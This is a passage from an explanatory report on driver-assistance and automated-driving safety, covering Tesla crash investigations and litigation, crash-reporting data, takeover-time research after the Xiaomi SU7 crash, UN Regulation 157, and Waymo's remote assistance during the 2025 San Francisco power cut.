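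The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using driver assistance, and the first news stories led with that. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), an Associated Press story from three days after the crash, begins with a Tesla "using an automated driving feature" slamming into a home, and only further down adds that nobody yet knew what role the feature had played. Tesla's head of self-driving soon gave a different account on X, writing that the driver had pushed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 mph and was still pressing it after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

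Federal investigators' first findings support his claim about the accelerator. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also handles city streets. The driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

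Press coverage then shifted too far toward blaming the driver. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the NTSB found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) says a human was steering the car. The NTSB has reported on the accelerator pedal but not the steering, and it has not yet determined a probable cause.

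A pedal reading also doesn't show why the pedal was down. A driver may floor the accelerator on purpose, mistake it for the brake, or lose consciousness with a foot on it. This driver told police that he had passed out. The Next Web also reports that investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough" and "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches suggest that he was dissatisfied with how the system drove, but they don't establish what happened that evening.

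### What the pedal overrides and what it leaves on

| | Key Largo: Autopilot | Katy: Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal | No more than 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 62 mph; the system's own limit was 45 mph | Over 70 mph in a 30 mph street |
| Speed control | Overridden until the driver lifts his foot | Overridden |
| Steering | Stayed on | NTSB has not yet reported |
| Cruise-control braking | Off while the pedal is down | NTSB has not yet reported |
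| Emergency braking | Did not activate; the two sides dispute whether the pedal had disabled it | NTSB has not yet reported |
| What the driver saw | A message that the cruise control would not brake | NTSB has not yet reported |

The Key Largo column shows how doubt about who is in control can arise. With ordinary cruise control, a driver who presses the accelerator is still steering, so it is clear who is doing what. With Autopilot, the driver who pressed the accelerator took over control of the speed, including slowing for traffic, while the software kept steering. The car stayed in its lane and felt much as it had a minute before, but now only the driver would brake for an obstacle, unless the emergency braking activated.

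The car gave him this information only as text. When a driver has overridden the cruise control for six seconds, the display shows a message that the cruise control will not brake. That message appeared about 66 seconds before the crash. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida is inconsistent about what came next. According to one note, there were no further alerts. According to another, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a second message. Neither message would have helped him while he was looking at the floor.

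This form of mode confusion is arguably harder to avoid than the BlueCruise kind, in which the whole system changes from hands-free to hands-on. Here, pressing the accelerator stops one part of the system while the other keeps working, and the driver may have been pressing it for a minute or more without thinking about it.

Carmakers have good reasons to let the accelerator override the software. A driver may need to accelerate out of danger, or to get the car moving when the software is slow to proceed at a junction. Switching off automated steering whenever the driver accelerates would create another hazard, because a driver who was looking down would then leave the lane as well. A safer design would probably keep the steering on, sound an alert if the override continues, and treat a long override with no hands on the wheel as a sign of inattention. Bainbridge's advice that automation should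 make its failures obvious also applies to partial handovers.

The case for confusion looks weaker in Katy, because a driver is much less likely to forget a fully pressed pedal than a light touch. A reader commenting on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) usefully distinguishes the overreliance in the Key Largo case from full throttle, which is active human control. The reader also raises the remaining design questions of whether the car detected that the road was ending and whether it could have cut power once it left the road. Those questions matter much more if the driver really was unconscious.

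### How a jury divided the fault

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, and *Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial in Miami in July 2025. The driver had settled separately before the trial. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, so Tesla's 33% share comes to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

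The plaintiffs did not have to show that the driver was blameless, only that a defect in the car or its warnings had also contributed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that they said the car should have had:

1. geofencing, which would have blocked Autopilot on a road like this one
2. a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
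3. automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Geofencing is the simplest of the three. The owner's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let the driver use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla replied that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that a block would not have stopped him from speeding, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Still, having to steer for himself at 62 mph would have given him a strong reason not to search the floor for his phone.

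Better monitoring seems the most persuasive theory, because Tesla had recorded this driver's misuse of Autopilot but had not significantly restricted his access to it. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because he would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot by then. But she admitted that it would be speculation to say he would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot.

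The braking theory is weaker. Tesla's system braked for objects in the car's path, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. Braking for everything outside the lane would produce more false alarms, and the Chamber points out that a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Ford gave investigators a similar reason for ignoring stationary objects at high speed. Even the plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated.

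In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver was the sole cause and that no car from 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its lawyers wrote that every other car would also have kept moving for a driver who was "telling it to 'go'", treating a light press on the pedal as a considered instruction. They also said that the experts had found no car from that year with all three features. That is a demanding test, and Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had the first two features.

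The punitive damages are more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life", according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) links the award to Tesla's record of earlier crashes, its overstatements about Autopilot and suggestions at trial that it had deleted crash data. Tesla objects that the judge had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida courts have almost abolished punitive damages in car-defect cases, and cites a 2025 state appeal ruling in Tesla's favor on what it considers very similar facts.

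Judge Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million, and the one-to-one ratio Tesla prefers would reduce it to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026.

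The split of fault may not apply to many other crashes, whatever happens on appeal. Marquette Law School notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who is 67% at fault for his own injuries collects nothing. Benavides Leon was a bystander, so the driver's share of fault reduced what Tesla owed but did not cancel it. The woman in Katy was also a bystander, and her family has sued both the driver and Tesla.

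### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The plaintiffs in Miami also blamed the name "Autopilot". NHTSA had similarly found in its own investigation that the name "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may lead people to trust the system too much. It noted that other makers generally use more modest words such as "assist". More broadly, it criticized Autopilot for taking a lot of control of the car while doing little to keep the driver involved.

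Tesla promoted the system with stronger claims than its name. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the Key Largo crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make the car less safe. There is no evidence that the driver saw or heard either claim, though he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

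There is little evidence that the name "Autopilot" changes drivers' behaviour. Cummings told the court that she had no study or data showing that it confused users. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, but their answers could reflect the name or anything else they had heard about Teslas. Still, 7% of a large fleet is a lot of cars, and a company has little excuse for giving a system that needs constant supervision a name that implies the opposite.

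California's Department of Motor Vehicles challenged Tesla most directly, accusing it of deceiving buyers with both names. In December 2025 an administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department instead gave the company time to change its wording. Tesla had not responded to years of criticism, but the threat of losing sales in its largest American market evidently led it to comply. By February 2026 it had avoided the suspension, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

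Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after regulators and car experts complained. The new name is more accurate, though "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". Buyers are also suing Tesla over what it said about the feature between October 2016 and August 2024, and a court has allowed them to proceed as a class. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla has appealed that decision, arguing that nobody has proved that every class member saw the disputed statement on its website.

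### What the federal crash reports can show

Single crashes can show how an interaction fails, but not how often, so people usually turn to NHTSA's database for that. Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report any crash they learn of if a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a tow, or involved someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

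Tesla filed 2,439 of these reports up to December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine makers filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB concluded in its BlueCruise report that these numbers largely reflect how companies find out about crashes. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's connected-car data does not include whether the airbags went off.

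Tesla's share of the crash reports falls from 85% to roughly 55% when reports that came from automatic data are excluded. Tesla filed 2,439 reports, which implies a total of about 2,870 for all makers. About 74% of these came from automatic data. Of the remaining 750 or so, which came from complaints, the press, police and similar sources, about 415 were Tesla's. That is still the largest share, but Tesla also has a large fleet in which driver assistance is common, and the database has no mileage data to calculate crash rates. The NTSB concluded that Level 2 crashes are probably underreported, mostly by makers other than Tesla.

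In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into why Tesla was not filing crash reports promptly. The published records are also incomplete, because NHTSA releases most of what it receives, but with redactions. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026, in which a Model Y crossed into oncoming traffic and killed the driver of another car. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance, but Tesla's redacted filing lists the system as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases from the same records.

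The system can be engaged during a crash without being at fault, however. The Katy crash also meets the reporting criteria, with the accelerator pressed to 100%. An outsider who knows only that the system was on cannot tell whether a crash resembles Katy, Key Largo or a plain software error, so redactions harm Tesla's critics and sometimes Tesla itself.

NHTSA can demand more information than it publishes, and it is running two large investigations of Full Self-Driving. One covers 3.2 million cars and concerns crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, when the system may fail to detect that visibility is poor or to warn the driver in time. In March 2026 the agency moved this investigation to the stage that can precede a recall. The other, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and began with 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, with more than a dozen crashes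 and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. The agency has also sent special teams to 46 Tesla crashes in the past decade, including the one in Katy.

In 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million cars to make Autopilot check more effectively that drivers were paying attention, but this does not seem to have solved the problem. Tesla still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, and counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix.

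### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Tesla says its automation makes driving safer, and it has long published figures in which cars using Autopilot crash far less often than cars without it. According to The Next Web, the company now claims that drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) go millions of miles between major crashes. Even if these figures are accurate, they are little evidence of whether the automation helped, because the miles driven with the system on differ from the miles driven with it off.

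Suppose the system has no effect on safety. New cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2 times per million miles on other roads, whether the driver or the system is steering. Older cars, which have fewer safety features and younger drivers on average, crash twice as often on both kinds of road. All these numbers are invented.

| 100 million miles in | On motorways | On other roads | Crashes |
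|---|---|---|---|
| New cars, system on | 90 million | 10 million | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| The same new cars, system off | 30 million | 70 million | 15 + 140 = 155 |
| Older cars without the system | 30 million | 70 million | 30 + 280 = 310 |

The useless system appears to cut crashes by more than half compared with the same cars driven by hand, and by almost four-fifths compared with the older cars. The first gap comes entirely from the type of road, and the second also from the age of the cars and their drivers. Even a system that raised the crash rate by half on every road would look good, because the first row would show about 98 crashes, still well below 155.

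Road type distorts the figures most for Autopilot, because Tesla intends its steering for highways. People also use Full Self-Driving on city streets, so road type may distort its figures less. But drivers still choose when to switch it on, and they tend to take over when the situation looks risky. Tesla's figures also measure the driver and the software together. A long distance between crashes may mean that the software rarely errs or that drivers catch most of its errors. It would be safe to stop watching only in the first case.

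A better approach is to compare similar cars with and without the feature. Cicchino (2024), an IIHS study that the NTSB cites, compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the study found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. The institute concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

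That is the best evidence here, but it has limits. The systems are old, and none was Tesla's. The comparison is between cars that have the feature and cars that don't, so if owners seldom switched it on, even a real benefit or harm would be hard to detect. It does separate the effects of partial automation from those of emergency braking, which has benefits of its own and which carmakers often sell in the same package. This evidence does not show that the lane-centring and cruise control at issue in Key Largo save lives, although Tesla's lawyers argue that punishing the company for Autopilot will discourage life-saving technology.

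Better answers would require data on miles driven as well as crashes, ideally by type of road. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report how far their cars travel with automation switched on. NHTSA has not done so. It also planned to consult on making cars record more about what their automation was doing before a crash, but dropped the plan.

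## The Xiaomi SU7 crash and the time a driver needs to take over

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h on an expressway near Tongling, in China's Anhui province, killing the driver and her two passengers. They were university students travelling to a civil service exam, according to Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025). The SU7 driver reacted before impact, about a second after the car warned her of an obstacle, whereas neither Ford driver reacted.

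### The last seconds before the barrier

Xiaomi published part of the car's data within days. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that controls speed, changes lanes and handles slip roads. It came on at 22:27:17, when the car was travelling at 116 km/h. The car later warned her that her hands were off the wheel, and Xiaomi described her as "slightly distracted", in the translation in TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025). These lapses seem to have happened about eight minutes before the crash, so they are weak evidence of where she was looking just before it.

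Roadworks had closed part of the expressway and pushed traffic into an oncoming lane. At 22:44:24 the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow the car. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that the driver took over within about a second, steered 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%, about half of what hard braking usually takes. The front passenger side hit the barrier, which suggests that she had steered partway past it.

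Published accounts disagree about how long the driver had. KrASIA gives two seconds from alert to impact in one passage and about four in another, while TechNode gives no more than three. At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres every second. The table is calculated as if the car held that speed for the first second and then slowed evenly to 97 km/h. The last column is hypothetical and shows the result if the driver had braked at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, from the moment she took over.

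| Alert to impact | Distance travelled | Distance left when she took over | Result of full braking from then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 62 m | 30 m | Hits the barrier at about 86 km/h |
| 3 s | 91 m | 59 m | Hits the barrier at about 35 km/h |
| 4 s | 121 m | 89 m | Stops about 24 m short |

She had almost no chance of avoiding a severe crash if she had only two seconds to react. With four, she could in theory have stopped, but only by braking immediately and as hard as possible, which few drivers do when they have just looked at an unfamiliar scene. She was also steering, and an engineer told 36Kr that turning the wheel so suddenly at that speed could easily make the car skid.

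The car's emergency braking apparently did not activate. TechNode reports that Xiaomi's system can brake for a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, but not for cones, barriers or guardrails. The car was the base version of the SU7, which has no lidar, a laser sensor that is better at detecting objects in the dark. An industry source told 36Kr that such camera systems can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway but become much less reliable beyond 60 metres. A car travelling at 116 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.1 seconds, so this car's sensors probably did not allow a much earlier warning.

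Shen reported on the Chinese news site Jiemian that Tongling's authorities had set up a special investigation team. The team does not appear to have published any findings, so the main evidence is still the data that Xiaomi chose to release. TechNode noted that the driver could be held liable, because every assistance system then available in China was Level 2 or lower. The driver's mother told a Chinese outlet that she had warned her daughter about relying on the system, and her daughter had replied that the technology was proven.

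### From the alert to steady control

A takeover consists of several steps, which overlap in practice:

1. The driver notices the alert.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver works out what is happening, including which lane is blocked, how fast the gap is closing and who is alongside.
4. The driver decides whether to brake, steer or do both.
5. The driver gets hands and feet to the controls and acts.
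6. The driver brings the car back to a steady speed and course.

Most research has timed only how long drivers take to make their first action. The largest collection of these timings is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Average takeover times for the 520 conditions tested ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

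Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. A visual task that left the hands free, such as reading from a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment, so tests with practised participants may underestimate how long a driver who has not taken over for months would need. In the few experiments that compared types of alert, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster after a sound or a vibration than after a visual signal alone. Age had no consistent effect.

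Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget, meaning the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. A slow takeover may therefore mean only that the driver saw no reason to hurry, and a fast one may mean that the driver was frightened.

These averages are a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that the drivers who crash are the outliers. The conditions with the longest average times also had the widest spread. Almost all of the 129 experiments took place in simulators, and only 5 used a real car.

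The Xiaomi driver's first action came after about one second, well under half the average. By the usual measure, it was an excellent takeover.

### Why a fast reaction can still end in a crash

Drivers put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex, and distraction does little to slow this. Understanding the scene and choosing what to do are harder. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, built a simulator test that made both of these steps demanding.

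The researchers recruited 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 and analysed data from 113. Each sat in a simulated Level 3 car travelling at 110 km/h behind another vehicle and read scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front moved into the left lane, revealing a stationary vehicle, and the car signalled the driver to take over. The driver had eight seconds before reaching it. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and after three seconds the first was in the driver's blind spot.

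Fifty of the 113 drivers (44%) crashed. Most of them hit the first fast car, not the obstacle, so they had usually responded to the request but changed lanes at the wrong moment. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and moved over after both fast cars had passed. The other 22 merged between the two cars.

Eight seconds was more than enough time to stop. A car at 110 km/h travels 244 metres in that time, and braking at 8 m/s² it needs about 58 metres to stop. A driver could have done nothing for six seconds, then braked hard in the same lane and still stopped in time. Most of the drivers who crashed had enough time to do this, but they did not correctly understand the traffic around them or chose a riskier manoeuvre than they needed. When later asked to mark the other vehicles and their speeds on a picture of the scene, the successful drivers did modestly better.

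The researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, and drivers in the simulator risked no injury, so the 44% does not estimate how often Level 3 takeovers would fail on real roads. But the figure also leaves out some failed takeovers, because they excluded five participants for technical problems or for improper manoeuvres such as losing control or not responding to the request.

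*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems on real roads, excluding those made just to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. For takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving.

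Physics explains part of this. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, the time to collision starts to rise only once the driver is decelerating, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than *c*²/*s*. For a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will stop closing after 25 metres and avoid a collision, but the time to collision will at first keep falling. The 78.5% therefore means that danger often peaks after the human has control, not that most drivers took over badly. A safety assessment that ends when the driver first brakes will miss that peak.

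Some of the real takeovers came much closer to a collision. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical cases, Wang and Zhou found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. The recordings come from people who had installed openpilot equipment in their cars, though about two-thirds of the clips show the manufacturer's own system driving. These enthusiasts may well supervise more closely than ordinary owners.

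Researchers have studied the last step, regaining steady control, less than the earlier ones. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* criticises earlier research for concentrating on the first physical response, and cites work in which some alert designs made drivers react faster but act less well. A louder or more urgent alarm could easily have that effect by making drivers move a foot to the pedal before they know whether they should brake.

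### How much warning the car owes the driver

The Xiaomi alerted its driver, but drivers using Level 2 partial automation are not guaranteed a warning, and neither Ford gave a useful one. A system also cannot warn about something it has not detected. In about 30% of Wang and Zhou's rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match the data.

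Even when a Level 2 system warns the driver, the warning may come too late to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their lane-keeping. The takeover requests came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did, which is too little time for almost any driver to respond.

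A Level 3 car has to request a takeover early enough for a driver who has been reading to respond safely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how much warning drivers need. It divides this time budget into the takeover time, which ends with the driver's first action, and a buffer in which the driver can understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. In the budgets that a set of experiments recommended, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, so drivers need most of the warning time after their first action.

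Researchers have often tested giving drivers seven seconds to take over, and the review cites evidence that this leaves them with a poor grasp of the situation. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers who get the request very early may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning to match, but the prediction has to be right for the slowest drivers, whose times are the hardest to predict.

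Long warnings also require the car to detect the need for them far ahead. In ten seconds, the notice that Mercedes gave its Level 3 drivers, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h, 322 metres at the Xiaomi's 116 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. TechNode reports that Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 also suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. A car can easily give that much notice of a motorway exit, which is on the map, but not of a barrier that its sensors pick up at 100 metres. At motorway speed, the car must therefore be able to deal with sudden obstacles itself.

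### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for Level 3 motorway systems and largely follows that logic. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

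The active system must also handle failures and obey traffic rules. When it reaches a limit, it issues a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. The regulation distinguishes events known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, from likely but unplanned ones, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or roadworks. As soon as the request starts, the car must switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. It cannot switch off a handheld phone, which the meta-analysis found delays drivers more.

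If nobody responds, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can bring it to a stop. It may change lanes to reach a hard shoulder or refuge area, but it may also stop in its own lane. Stopping protects the people inside from an uncontrolled crash, but a stationary car in a motorway lane at night is the kind of obstacle both BlueCruise cars failed to avoid.

When a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it, the regulation requires the system to perform an emergency manoeuvre itself rather than simply hand control to the driver. The system must also avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Under these rules, the car would have had to deal with a barrier like the one at Tongling. Because the SU7 was a Level 2 car, the driver had to do so, with at most about four seconds' notice.

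### Carmakers drop Level 3 while China begins to allow it

Level 3 cars are barely available in Europe. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reported in early 2026 that only BMW's 7 Series and Mercedes's S-Class and EQS offered Level 3, and that both makers were withdrawing it. BMW had launched its version in March 2024 for about €6,000. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. According to BMWBlog, it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3°C. BMW confirmed that the updated 7 Series would not have it. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). European buyers will therefore probably have no new Level 3 model available in late 2026.

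China has begun permitting Level 3 systems while becoming stricter about Level 2. In April 2025, less than three weeks after the Tongling crash, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. In September it published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027. In December it issued its first two Level 3 permits, for designated roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

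The advertising limits address a real problem. Before the crash, Chinese makers were competing to put motorway assistance into ever cheaper cars, and 36Kr expected nearly 10 million cars with it to be sold in China in 2025. Engineers who worked on such systems told the outlet that they avoided using them at night, which buyers could not easily learn from an advertisement. But a more modest name would not have given the Xiaomi driver more time to take over. A standard can give drivers more time only if it makes cars detect obstacles sooner or brake for them.

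Critics of Level 3 argue that makers should skip it and go straight to cars that never need a driver. When a Level 3 car reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, after encouraging that same driver to stop paying attention. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement. The car must also be able to reach a safe stop if the driver does nothing, so the maker pays for much of what a driverless car needs, but the owner still cannot sleep during the drive. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) says that BMW's system remained a novelty for most buyers and that the handover problem "was managed rather than solved".

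The manufacturers attribute their retreat to demand and cost. When BMW launched its system, it said in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* that Level 3 improved both comfort and safety. In March 2026 its head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, and that BMW would pursue it again if a workable business model emerged. Mercedes is developing a new version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), along with a driverless system, according to WardsAuto. A faster system would be far more useful to buyers than one for traffic jams, but it would need to see more than twice as far ahead to give the driver the same ten seconds to take over.

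The critics' argument that people take over badly applies even more to Level 2+ than to Level 3. BMW and Mercedes are now selling Level 2+ instead, and it also relies on drivers taking over, often at higher speeds than the companies' Level 3 systems allowed and with no guaranteed warning. The argument is a strong case against Level 3 if the alternative is a car that never hands over.

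## Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut and the staff who help them remotely

A Waymo robotaxi operates at Level 4, so its passenger never has to take over. But when its software has low confidence in what to do, the car can send a request for help to staff who may be on another continent. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and some waited at junctions for a reply.

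### What the cars did at dark traffic lights

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then cross in turn. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that the software sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The car then waits for the answer, which usually comes promptly.

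The first lights failed around noon. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests for remote help rose far above normal and answers slowed. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, about 64. Waymo says ordinary traffic jams caused some of the 1,593 stops, so the number caused by unanswered questions to remote staff is lower, but the company has not published that number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi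 numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo initially refused to give even the total, citing trade secrets.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Asking a person is sensible when a single car needs confirmation, but it works badly for a large fleet in a power cut because all the cars need confirmation at once for the same reason.

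Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. The timing supports him, because Waymo knew about the power cut two hours before the requests surged. It had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because the power had failed at its own buildings.

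### How remote assistance differs from remote driving

California's rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, or sets it a new goal, while the software does the driving.

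Waymo's remote staff assist its cars. Waymo says they don't watch particular cars, in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that his office published with letters from other companies. A request for help goes to an available person with the right training, who answers it and returns to a general pool. The simplest tasks are checking whether a car is clean or occupied, and a harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car's software can reject a suggestion or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path.

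Letters from other companies describe more of what remote staff see. Zoox's staff can see what the car's sensors detect and the car's planned next move. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote assistant, who approves it or replaces it with another.

Waymo told Markey that its cars often send a request even when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But it told the CPUC that cars at dark signals wait until staff respond. Both accounts can be true if they describe different kinds of request, though only the one given to the CPUC explains why cars stood still during the power cut.

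Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. The table shows the six that carry passengers or supply technology for doing so. It combines their letters with the delay figures in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and staff.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
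| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never used outside training | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Advise, suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Las Vegas | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
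| May Mobility | Advise | Company headquarters | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |

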